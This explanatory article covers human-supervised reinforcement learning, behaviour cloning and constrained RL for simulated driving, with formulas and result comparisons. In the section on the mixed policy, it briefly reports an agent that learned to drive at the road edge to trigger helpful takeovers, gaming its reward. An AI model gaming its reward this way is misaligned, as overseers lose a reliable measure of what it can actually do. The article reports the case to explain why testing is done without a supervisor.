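# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for driving: how much supervision and experience it needs

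## Training a driving agent while a person can take the wheel

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning trains an automated driver under supervision. A computer program, the agent, drives a car (simulated in most experiments) and improves with practice, while a person watches and can take the controls at any moment. The approach falls between two older ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, and on a road many of the errors are crashes. In behaviour cloning, the agent copies recordings of a good driver, which causes no crashes but prepares it badly for situations missing from the recordings. Training under supervision lets the agent practise and has a person take over at the worst moments, but it takes up that person's time.

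*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a typical session. A person sits at a screen with hands on a steering wheel while the agent drives through simulated traffic. If the car heads for a row of cones without slowing down, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel, steers round the cones, and hands the car back once the road is clear. The computer stores what the person did and what the agent would have done, and it keeps updating the agent during the drive. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, where a step is one cycle of sensing, acting and moving on. The person drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps.

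Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used a shorter session in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, training an agent for 10,000 steps in 12 minutes. The supervisor used a game controller instead of a steering wheel. The screen showed the car's predicted path over the next second, with red dots where it led to a collision, so that the supervisor could step in early.

People may take over even when no crash is close. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) told participants to step in whenever they saw any sign of danger, the car broke a traffic rule, or it did something they would not have done. They also advised participants to drive the first one or two trips entirely by hand, because an untrained agent is not yet useful.

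### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides a drive into steps. At each step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the situation in numbers, and chooses an *action*, here a setting for steering and acceleration. It chooses according to its *policy*, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. After each action the environment changes and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step, such as a point for each metre gained. An *episode* is one drive from start to finish, or to failure.

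The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. These experiments often use γ = 0.99. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away then counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A *value function* estimates the return still to come. The most important one here, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The learner improves this estimate by moving it toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. An agent with a good Q can drive by picking the action with the highest value.

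Many algorithms keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and draw random batches from it to reuse in training. This is possible only in *off-policy* learning, where the algorithm can use steps produced by an older version of the agent or by someone else. *On-policy* learning uses only steps that the current policy has produced. Of two standard algorithms that recur in the comparisons, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is off-policy and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is on-policy. The difference matters for takeovers because the agent does not produce the driving during a takeover.

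### Who is driving during training

While the training lasts, neither the agent nor the person drives alone. Write π_n for the agent's policy (n for novice) and π_h for the person's. Let I(s, a) equal 1 if the person rejects action a in state s, and 0 if the person lets it pass. The policy that actually moves the car is then

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\bigl(1 - I(s,a)\bigr) + \pi_h(a \mid s)\,G(s), \qquad G(s) = \int I(s,a')\,\pi_n(a' \mid s)\,da'$$

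The first term covers the agent's actions that the person accepts. G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the person rejects, in which case the action comes from the person's policy instead. Researchers call π_b the behaviour policy, though "mixed policy" is more descriptive.

For example, a van might be standing in the left lane while the agent steers left with probability 0.7, goes straight with probability 0.2 and steers right with probability 0.1. The person takes over only when the agent chooses to steer left, and then always steers right. The mixed policy therefore goes straight with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8. It never hits the van, whereas the agent alone would hit it with probability 0.7.

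That gap is the reason for testing the agent alone. Scores and crash counts in training reflect both the agent and the supervisor, so a low number of crashes may show little more than an alert supervisor. Training also carries a less obvious danger, because an agent rewarded for whatever the mixed policy achieves can gain from bad actions that bring in a better driver. This happened in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021): without a limit on takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, and it completed no test drive unaided. Researchers therefore remove the supervisor for every test. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), for example, the agent drove 100 test episodes by itself after every 200 steps of training.

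The formula assumes that the person judges each proposed action before the car moves, which nobody can do ten times a second. Peng and colleagues displayed the agent's intended action in advance only in a slow puzzle game, because driving leaves no time to look at it. A human supervisor reacts, somewhat late, to where the car is heading and then keeps control for many steps. The formula fits much better when a trained neural network acts as the supervisor, as it does in many experiments. The network can calculate how likely it would have been to choose the agent's action itself. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, the network took over whenever that probability fell below 0.05.

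### The MetaDrive simulator

Most of the evidence comes from the simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) presented in *MetaDrive*. It builds roads by picking a block at random (a straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout or junction), giving it random dimensions and joining it to an open end of the existing network. If the new block would cross an existing road, the simulator tries another, and after too many failures it removes the previous block and starts again from there. Other cars react to the agent and follow simple rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. For its safety tasks, MetaDrive also scatters cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road.

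Researchers generate roads so that they can test agents on new ones. Agents trained on a single map did much worse on other maps, and the gap closed as the number of training maps grew. Later experiments therefore use separate scenes for training and testing, typically 50 of each. The test scenes are "unseen" only in the sense that the agent hasn't trained on them, since the same program generated both sets. When the MetaDrive team tested agents on scenes rebuilt from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, training on more generated roads brought no improvement.

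The agent receives 259 numbers at each step. Of these, 240 are distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions, up to 50 metres, like the readings of a laser scanner. The other 19 describe the car (speed, heading, steering, distance to the edges of the road) and the direction of the next checkpoints on the route. Because the agent doesn't have to recognise objects in camera images, step counts from this version of the task are a poor guide to what a car with cameras would need. The agent outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration, where negative acceleration means braking.

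For algorithms that learn from a reward, MetaDrive supplies

$$R = (d_t - d_{t-1}) + 0.1\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} + R_{\text{term}}$$

where d is the distance along the lane in metres, v is the speed and v_max is 80 km/h. The last term applies only when the episode ends: 10 points for arriving (20 in some later papers), and a penalty of 5 for leaving the road. A car at 36 km/h covers a metre per step and earns about 1.05 points for it. The return of a completed drive, when researchers report it without discounting, is consequently not much more than the length of the route in metres, which helps in reading result tables full of returns around 350.

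Two other scores matter more. The *test success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches its destination. The *crash cost* rises by 1 at each step of contact in MetaDrive, so a long scrape can count several times, although Peng and colleagues describe the total as the number of crashes. Neither score is much use without the other, because in the safety tasks the car drives on after a collision, and an agent can hit two cones, arrive, and count as successful.

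Both scores are still in use. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) report them for a recent method in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*. They describe a set-up in which a collision ends the episode, so a crash total from it is not directly comparable with one from a set-up where the car can continue and crash again.

### Four meanings of sample efficiency

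Papers on this subject often claim high "sample efficiency", meaning that the agent learns a lot from little data. The phrase can refer to at least four quantities. *Environment steps* count all experience, whoever is driving. *Human-driven steps* are those in which the person's action controls the car, and the *takeover rate* is their share of environment steps. *Watched steps* are those in which the person has to pay attention, whether driving or not. *Training crashes* are the total crash cost accumulated while the agent learns.

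If a person supervises a whole one-hour session at MetaDrive's usual ten steps a second, they watch 36,000 environment steps. At a takeover rate of one quarter, they drive for 9,000 of those steps, or 15 minutes, and spend the other 45 minutes ready to drive. A paper that reports only "9,000 steps of human data" leaves out three quarters of the person's working time.

The omission would matter little if every method required constant watching, but methods differ on exactly this point. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, distinguish *human-gated* training, where the person decides when to take over, from *robot-gated* training, where the agent decides when to ask. Suppose that one method of each type produces an equally good driver, at these invented costs:

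| Cost of training | Human-gated method | Robot-gated method |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Human-driven steps | 9,000 | 12,000 |
| Takeover rate | 25% | 20% |
| Watched steps | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Training crashes | 20 | 90 |

The human-gated method needs less experience and less human driving, and it leads to fewer crashes, but it takes an hour of the supervisor's attention, compared with 20 minutes for the robot-gated method. The robot-gated method can also have a lower takeover rate even though its supervisor drives for longer, because the rate is human driving as a share of total experience, and its total is larger.

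Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps watched by a supervisor, which was a trained network. A human-gated method reached that limit in 2,000 environment steps, of which the supervisor drove about 400. Their own robot-gated method reached it after 7,700 environment steps, of which the supervisor drove about 1,900. Both methods therefore took the same amount of the supervisor's attention. The human-gated method used roughly a quarter as many environment steps and supervisor-driven steps, but it produced the weaker agent.

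Their accounting assumes that nobody needs to watch until the agent asks. This is harmless when the supervisor is a network and the car is simulated, but on a road, a person who is not watching cannot prevent a crash that the agent has failed to foresee. *UniIntervene++* (2026), on robot learning outside simulation, describes a compromise in which a second learned program decides when to step in and what to do, while a human can still take over as a safety backstop. This should reduce how much the person drives, but it may not reduce how much they watch, because someone who has to react within a second must keep watching.

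Attention is arguably the scarcest of the four. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely people can train robots in this way, because supervisors tire, react late and cost money. Environment steps are easy to collect in a simulator and become expensive only on a real vehicle. How much weight each of the four deserves therefore depends on where the training takes place, and a single figure for sample efficiency doesn't show how they were weighted.

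The time a given number of steps takes also depends on how fast the simulator runs. Peng and colleagues ran theirs in real time so that the driving would feel natural, and 37,000 steps took about an hour. The 12-minute session with the game controller contained 10,000 steps, or nearly 17 minutes of simulated driving, so that simulator must have run faster than real time. All four counts also leave out some human and machine effort. Peng and colleagues' participants first practised until they had completed at least ten successful drives, and the stand-in experts usually need about 20 million steps of their own training before they can supervise.

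### Taking over and other kinds of help

A person can help a learning agent in other ways, and each gives the agent different information. Peng and colleagues mainly distinguish passive involvement, where the person does not protect the agent while it drives, from active involvement, where the person can decide when to step in.

Advice on request is passive because the person supplies an action only when the agent is unsure and asks for one. The person is free between requests, but the agent may be confident in a wrong action and never ask. In robot-gated takeover, the agent also chooses when to involve the person, who then drives for a while instead of supplying one action.

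With rating, the person gives feedback even later, by comparing finished drives and judging which was better. The agent then learns to produce more drives like the ones the person preferred. The person can rate drives at any time, and the method suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. Peng and colleagues give the example of setting the force at every joint of a six-legged robot. For driving, however, rating comes too late to prevent a crash, and a rating of a whole drive doesn't identify which action made it worse or what the agent should have done instead.

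A person can protect the car by ending the episode just before a collision. The agent then learns that it went wrong somewhere, but not how to recover, because nobody shows it. Li and colleagues also object that this method is harder to use in the real world, where the car can't be returned to the start instantly as it can in a simulator.

When a person takes over, they reject the agent's action, supply another for the same situation, and let the drive continue, so the agent also gains experience of what follows a rescue. But the method needs someone who can do the task well and react in time. *ParkingWorld* (2026) lists recent uses of human correction in driving and robot arm control, including a driving method based on shared control, where human and machine commands act together. Wasif and colleagues also blend commands, but they mix the agent's action with that of an automatic safety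 rule and let the human override the result. Once a system blends commands, the executed action may not come entirely from any one source, so a count of human-driven steps no longer has a clear meaning.

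## What behaviour cloning can learn from recorded driving

Behaviour cloning treats driving as a prediction problem. A person drives, a computer records the state and the person's action at every step, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the state. The agent itself doesn't drive until training is over. Training usually adjusts the network to minimise the *log loss*

$$L_{BC}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

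where D is the recording. The loss is small when the agent gives a high probability to what the person did, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Some experimenters use the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action instead. Theorists often just count the share of steps at which the agent would have acted differently.

All of these measures average over the states that the person reached. Once the agent drives, its own actions determine which states come next, and it may reach some that the person never did. This mismatch, called *distribution shift*, is the basis of the main theoretical objection to behaviour cloning.

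### How small errors add up

The objection is that the agent's errors compound. A trained agent makes few errors in states like those in the recording, but each one puts the car somewhere the person would not have been, perhaps half a metre too far to the left. A good driver is rarely that far off, so the recording contains few examples of how to get back. The agent is then more likely to make a second error, which takes the car further from the recorded states, and so on until it leaves the road or hits something.

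Two of these premises do not always hold. If the driver wanders and corrects, the recording contains many examples of returning to the lane. A network that has learned to steer towards the middle of the lane may also do so from positions it has never seen. The theory therefore describes what can go wrong in the worst case, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

Even if the error rate stays constant, the expected loss can grow faster than the length of the drive. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step and cannot recover from one. Its chance of driving 1,000 steps (100 seconds in MetaDrive) without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If every step before the error earns one point, the agent loses on average 4.9 points on a 100-step drive and 368 points on a 1,000-step drive, which is 75 times as much for a drive ten times as long. To finish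 95% of the 1,000-step drives, the agent could make an error only about once in 20,000 steps.

Ross and Bagnell proved the general version in 2010. Let H be the number of steps in a drive, let each step be worth between 0 and 1 point, and let ε be the share of steps at which the clone disagrees with the expert, measured on the expert's own drives. If J is the expected return, π* the expert and π̂ the clone, then up to a constant factor

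$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon H^2$$

The inequality has two factors of H because the first error can come at any of H steps and can then spoil up to H steps of reward. Ross and Bagnell also constructed a three-state problem in which the loss grows this fast, so nobody can tighten the inequality without adding an assumption.

The size of ε depends on how much driving the clone has seen. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the argument for an agent that picks its policy from a finite set Π that includes the expert's own. With n recorded drives, ε is at most about log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not include the length of the drives. A longer drive contains more steps, but they depend on one another, and an extra minute on the same straight road may teach the agent nothing. Together the two results give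 a loss of up to about H² log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the drives are ten times as long, the clone could need a hundred times as many of them to stay within the same number of points of the expert.

### Labelling the agent's own states with DAgger

When a recording lacks the states the agent ends up in, one remedy is to collect those states. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, does this in rounds. In each round, the agent drives, the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state the agent reached, and the computer adds these labelled states to the data and retrains the agent.

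Its guarantee needs an assumption about how much one bad action can cost. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then letting the expert drive. The *recoverability parameter* is the largest possible loss from one wrong action:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a}\,\bigl[\,Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

DAgger's loss is then at most about μH log|Π|/n. If the expert can always repair an error within a few steps, μ is a small constant and this bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². If one action can ruin the whole drive, μ is as large as H, so the bound grows in proportion to H² and DAgger loses its advantage.

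Driving has both kinds of error. In MetaDrive's safety tasks, a car that clips a cone loses little reward because it can keep driving, while a car that leaves the road ends the episode and loses all the remaining reward. Since μ is a maximum over all states and actions, it is large if even one action in one state takes the car off the road. The linear bound is therefore weaker for driving than it first appears, although an agent that rarely comes near such states may do much better than the bound.

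The early form of DAgger randomly switches control between the agent and the expert, which Peng and colleagues consider unrealistic with a human driver. Later variants, such as human-gated DAgger, let the person choose when to take over.

### When cloning avoids the penalty for length

For more than a decade, these two bounds were a standard reason to prefer interaction to recordings. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap between them comes from how theorists had analysed cloning. The earlier proofs count wrong steps and assume the worst about each. Foster and colleagues instead analyse whole drives, for a clone trained with the log loss.

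A short calculation gives the idea for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Suppose that some candidate policy would disagree with the expert at least once in a share p of drives. The chance that it agrees throughout n recorded drives is (1 − p)^n. With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most |Π|(1 − p)^n, which is below δ once p reaches log(|Π|/δ)/n. A policy that fits the whole recording therefore disagrees with the expert in at most about that share of new drives, and in all the others it drives exactly as the expert would. If a drive is worth at most R points, the loss is no more than

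$$R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

For example, with 1,000 candidates, 100 recorded drives and δ = 0.05, the clone departs from the expert in at most about 10% of drives, whether a drive lasts 100 steps or 1,000. The bound on lost reward doesn't depend on the drive's length either if the only reward is a single point for arriving. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with H, as it does for DAgger when errors are easy to repair.

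The result depends on three conditions. The candidate policies must include the expert's. The agent must use one policy for the whole drive, as the networks in these experiments do, because the quadratic penalty returns if each step has a separate policy. The expert must also be deterministic. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic penalty is unavoidable for an expert who acts partly at random when every step earns reward, unless something like recoverability holds. Human drivers act partly at random, since they don't steer through the same bend in exactly the same way each time.

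Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. They varied the length of the task and rescaled the reward so that length alone would not change the score. The clone's shortfall stayed the same on longer walks and shrank slightly in longer games. Because the experts were neural networks, the tests don't show how task length would affect the shortfall of a clone trained on human demonstrations.

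Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no interactive method can improve on cloning with the log loss, even in easy environments. This result concerns the worst case over possible sets of policies. They think interaction probably does help in practice and that the usual assumptions are too coarse to capture its benefits. The possible sources of benefit they name include exploration, where the learner reaches states in which the expert's answer is especially informative, and advantages that depend on how the policy is represented.

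For driving, the condition most likely to fail is that the agent can copy the expert perfectly. In MetaDrive, the person sees a rendered scene and remembers the last few seconds, while the agent receives only 259 numbers describing the present. Quite possibly, no policy available to the agent matches the person in every situation. If so, the calculation above no longer applies, but corrections could still help because the agent can learn from them which of its errors lead to trouble.

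These bounds count drives, so they don't measure how much a policy learns from an hour of a person's time. Because DAgger's expert labels every step, n drives of H steps require nH labels with either DAgger or behaviour cloning. With takeovers, the person labels only some of the steps but also has to watch the rest. A bound that compared takeovers with recordings would have to account for labels and attention separately.

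### Behaviour cloning in MetaDrive

Papers on takeovers usually include behaviour cloning as a baseline. It usually does badly, though how badly varies a great deal. In the table, "network" means that a network stood in for the human expert, and driving time assumes ten steps a second.

| Source of the recording | Recorded steps | Driving time | Expert's success rate | Clone's success rate | Failures per route |
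|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (Li and colleagues) | 36,000 | 1 hour | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Human (Peng and colleagues, *Learning from Active Human Involvement*) | 30,000 | 50 min | 0.97 | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| Human (Cai and colleagues) | 20,000 | 33 min | 0.95 | 0.00 | about 6 |
| Human, one map (Peng and colleagues, 2021) | 15,000 | 25 min | 0.95 | 0.00 | – |
| Network (Cai and colleagues) | 20,000 | 33 min | 0.83 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
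| Network (the robot-gated experiment described earlier) | 2,000 | 3 min | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Network (Peng and colleagues, 2021) | 250,000 | 7 hours | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.6 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that a failure ends the drive and is equally likely at every point of the route. If a clone would fail λ times per route on average, its success rate is e^(−λ), and on average it completes (1 − e^(−λ))/λ of the route. The assumption is crude, since a clone may fail at every roundabout and nowhere else, but it fits the measurements well. For success rates of 0.12 and 0.33, it predicts that the clones complete 42% and 60% of the route; the measured figures are 46% and 62%. The human clone in Cai and colleagues' experiment never arrived, so its entry is calculated from the 16% of the route that it completed.

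A clone can learn something about driving and still have a success rate near zero. Li and colleagues' clone earned an average return of 102, against 358 for the person it copied, so it typically drove more than a quarter of the way before something went wrong. Measured in failures per route, success rates of 0.12 and 0.33 differ by a factor of two, and the whole range from 0.01 to 0.57 spans a factor of about eight. The 0.01 figure is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A success rate of 0.04 would mean 3.2 failures per route instead of 4.6.

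### Why the results differ so much

The amount of driving alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. Three minutes of one network's driving produced a better clone than 33 minutes of another network's, and a far better one than an hour of a person's.

Human drivers' inconsistency may be one reason their clones drive poorly. Cai and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they cloned 20,000 steps from a person and 20,000 from a network on the same benchmark. The person drove better, with a success rate of 0.95 against 0.83, but the person's clone completed only 16% of the route while the network's completed 46%. The source of the recording therefore matters even when its length is the same. A person's control device can also add variation that has little to do with the road. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement*, Peng and colleagues noticed that gamepad users tended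 to push the stick to its limits. But the gap between the clones may also arise because a person sees more than the agent does, whereas the network chooses its actions from the same 259 numbers that its clone receives, so the clone could in principle learn to copy it exactly. No experiment in the table separates these two explanations.

Another possible explanation is that good drivers make too few mistakes for the clone to learn how to recover from them. The person in Li and colleagues' recording finished 98% of drives and averaged 0.16 crashes per drive. The network that Peng and colleagues used in 2021 finished 86% and averaged 1.26 crashes. Its policy was also partly random, so it probably made and corrected small deviations constantly. A clone may therefore learn better from a recording of a slightly worse driver.

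Cai and colleagues tested something close to this by switching off parts of their method. In one version, the agent learned only by cloning what a network did during takeovers. It reached a success rate of 0.42 from 2,000 such steps, compared with 0.12 from 20,000 steps of the network's ordinary driving. This is the best evidence that the choice of states matters, because both results come from one paper and one kind of expert, and the smaller dataset gave the higher success rate. It does not establish that recoveries in particular made the difference, because takeovers also concentrate on difficult places such as rows of cones, and the agent drove for some 10,000 steps in the simulator while the data was collected. The paper also reports no measure of spread for the 0.42 figure.

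The comparison looks even weaker beside the robot-gated experiment, where 2,000 steps of a network's ordinary driving gave 0.33. Against that baseline, the advantage of takeover data is smaller: 0.9 failures per route compared with 1.1, rather than with 2.1.

Ten times as much data gave a worse clone, even though the two stand-in experts drove about equally well and the same research group had trained both with the same algorithm for 20 million steps. A likely explanation is that the researchers trained or selected the clones differently. The robot-gated results come from the best saved version of each agent, which raises scores. Cai and colleagues list no training settings for the clone with 20,000 steps, and Peng and colleagues list none for theirs in *Learning from Active Human Involvement*, so readers cannot check whether either clone was well tuned.

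Two other studies do list their settings. Li and colleagues and, in 2021, Peng and colleagues both trained their clones with batches of 32 steps, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 200,000 "epochs". Li's clone reached 0.01 and Peng's reached 0.57, so a difference in listed settings is not the reason. But Li's clone learned from 36,000 steps of human driving in 50 training scenes, and Peng's from 250,000 steps driven by a network in 100 scenes. The two results can't show how much each of these differences contributed. The same settings may also have suited one dataset better than the other. If "epochs" here means single updates, as seems likely, Li's clone went through its recording about 180 times and Peng's about 26 times, which would have given Li's clone far more opportunity to memorise its data.

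Unfamiliar roads are probably not the main problem either. In a small trial in the 2021 study, a person recorded 15,000 steps on a single map. The clone trained on them never reached the destination and earned a return of 33, compared with about 220 for the person. It failed about as early in the route as the clones tested on new maps.

### Other ways to use the same recordings

Two methods that often appear beside behaviour cloning are designed to get more out of a recording. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that this network classifies as the expert's. The agent has to drive to produce its steps, so during training it encounters the consequences of its own errors, which a clone never does. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) is a form of offline reinforcement learning,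 so it learns from recorded steps and their rewards without driving. An ordinary value function tends to overrate actions that the recording doesn't contain, because there is no data to correct those estimates. CQL lowers the values of the agent's own choices and raises the values of the recorded actions.

| Recording | Cloning | GAIL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 human steps | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
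| 30,000 human steps | 0.07 | 0.00 | – |
| 20,000 human steps | 0.00 | 0.14 | – |
| 20,000 network steps | 0.12 | 0.34 | – |
| 250,000 network steps | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GAIL beats cloning in four of the five rows, though its lead in the last row is much smaller than the variation between runs. But it needs the kind of experience that cloning avoids. Cai and colleagues gave it a million simulator steps in addition to the recording. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it accumulated a crash cost of about 3,700 during training. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement*, it accumulated about 25,900 over two million steps and still had no successful test drives at the end. Where crashes are expensive, GAIL is a poor substitute for either recordings or supervision.

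CQL can learn without doing any driving, but it needs a reward for every recorded step, which a log of human driving does not supply by itself. When trained on one hour of human driving, it reached the destination more often than the clone but drove far more dangerously, with a crash cost of 6.8 per test drive against the clone's 1.0. When trained on 250,000 steps recorded from a network's driving, it had the highest success rate of any method trained on that recording, and its crash cost fell to 0.24. Some of CQL's performance comes from cloning, since its training began with a long cloning phase.

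In the last comparison, DAgger reached a success rate of 0.66 and the clone reached 0.57, but both methods' rates varied by 0.12 between runs. The gain is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is much smaller than the contrast between a quadratic and a linear penalty might suggest.

### The effect of more recorded driving

An hour of driving is a very small recording. By the bounds above, the clone's loss is inversely proportional to the number of recorded drives, so extra data should help most at the small sizes used for the baselines in takeover papers. None of these papers plots cloning success against the amount of driving from one expert with everything else fixed, and the rows of the first table differ in too many ways to show this relationship.

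Some of their results show that cloning achieves more than a success rate of 0.01 implies, because a clone that almost never finishes a route can still be a useful starting point for further training. Li and colleagues needed a clone to start two takeover methods from. They found that 10,000 or 20,000 human steps were too few to give it basic driving skills, and settled on 30,000. One of the two methods, which gives extra weight to the person's corrections, then reached a success rate of 0.64 after 20,000 further steps. A narrower task also needs less data. *Learning from Active Human Involvement* reports that in CARLA, another driving simulator, a clone trained on 5,000 human steps completed 42% of the route on average and arrived in 20% of tests, though it was tested in the town where it had trained.

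The clone with the most data was trained on 250,000 steps of driving by a neural network. It earned 92% of this expert's return and crashed about a tenth as often, 0.13 times per drive compared with 1.26. No other method in the comparison had fewer crashes, including the takeover method that the paper introduced. But the clone drove too cautiously, averaging 15 km/h, while the agent trained with takeovers averaged 27.5 km/h and arrived more often. The compounding-error argument predicts a different kind of failure, in which the clone drifts off the road.

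Foster and colleagues also count self-driving among the fields where imitation learning has achieved state-of-the-art results, so a score near zero from an hour of simulated driving can't be the limit of the approach. The score is better evidence about small datasets, since no study in the table cloned more than one hour of human driving. A person would need about seven hours to record 250,000 steps, whereas Li and colleagues' takeover session took 50 minutes.

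## What constrained reinforcement learning costs in steps and crashes

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent practises alone, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, without recordings of human driving or a supervisor. It receives two signals instead of one, a reward for progress and a cost for crashes, which an engineer writes in advance. The agent must find out for itself which actions lead to crashes.

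### A limit on expected cost

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, as before, and let J_C(π) be the expected total cost of a drive. In MetaDrive, J_C is roughly the average number of collisions per drive. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where the engineer chooses the limit d. Li and colleagues set d = 1 for the constrained methods in their comparison.

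A simpler approach, called reward shaping, subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every crash, but the penalty is hard to choose. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent a great deal of time outside the safe area. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A limit on crashes is easier to set because the engineer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

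### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to enforce the limit is to let the computer find the penalty. It combines the two goals in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The *multiplier* λ is the price of a crash in points of return. Training alternates between two adjustments. The agent drives a batch of episodes and changes its policy to increase J − λJ_C, treating the price as fixed. The computer then compares the average cost of the batch with the limit and changes the price:

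$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

Suppose the limit is 1 crash per drive and the step size K_I is 0.1. If a batch averages 3 crashes per drive, the multiplier rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. If a later batch averages 0.5 crashes per drive, the multiplier falls by 0.05.

Raising the multiplier by 0.2 has little effect at first. A metre of progress in MetaDrive earns about one point, so a multiplier of 0.2 makes a crash no worse than losing 20 centimetres of progress. Suppose the agent starts to slow down for obstacles only when the multiplier reaches 5, and averages three crashes per drive until then. At 0.2 per update, the multiplier needs 25 updates to reach 5. With 4,000 steps per update, the batch size Li and colleagues used for PPO, this takes 100,000 steps.

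### Oscillation and PID control

The multiplier is also late to come down. It rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it is highest when the cost reaches the limit. The penalty on risky driving is then too large, and the agent becomes overcautious. The multiplier falls slowly because the cost cannot go below zero. With a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.1, it can drop by at most 0.1 per update, however carefully the agent drives. Once it is low enough, risky driving again increases the agent's penalized return, and the cycle can restart.

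Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these swings to the update rule. Control engineers would call it *integral control*, because the correction depends on the sum of all past errors. A thermostat that worked this way would go on heating an already warm room to make up for the cold morning. Stooke and colleagues added two terms that engineers routinely use alongside the integral:

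$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess over the limit, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The "PID" in *PID control* stands for proportional, integral and derivative.

If the cost stays at 3 for ten updates and then drops to 0.5, the integral term alone, with K_I = 0.1, raises the multiplier to 2 and then lowers it to 1.95 at the next update. With a proportional term added at K_P = 1, the multiplier reaches 4, half of it from the proportional term, and then falls to 1.45 at the next update. The proportional term therefore makes the multiplier rise sooner when the limit is violated and fall sooner afterwards. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still under the limit but rising towards it.

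Stooke and colleagues tested the PID rule in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals among hazards. The ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most tasks. Adding the proportional term damped most of the swings while keeping returns high. Raising the integral gain, K_I, also removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns fell. In driving, Peng and colleagues found in 2021 that SAC with the ordinary multiplier was highly unstable, so they used PID control for their constrained SAC baseline.

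### Small policy changes in CPO

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every policy during training near the limit. Before each update it predicts what a changed policy would cost. The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a), which measures how much more cost follows from taking action a in state s than from the current policy's usual behaviour. CPO accepts a new policy π only if

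$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d$$

where π_k is the current policy and costs are discounted. The average is over states that the *current* policy visits, because the computer has no data yet on where the new one will go. The prediction is therefore good only if the two policies are similar. CPO enforces this with a *trust region*, a cap δ on the average difference between their action probabilities, and looks for the highest reward within both restrictions. If the current policy is already over the limit and no small change would bring it back, CPO ignores the reward for one update and simply lowers the cost.

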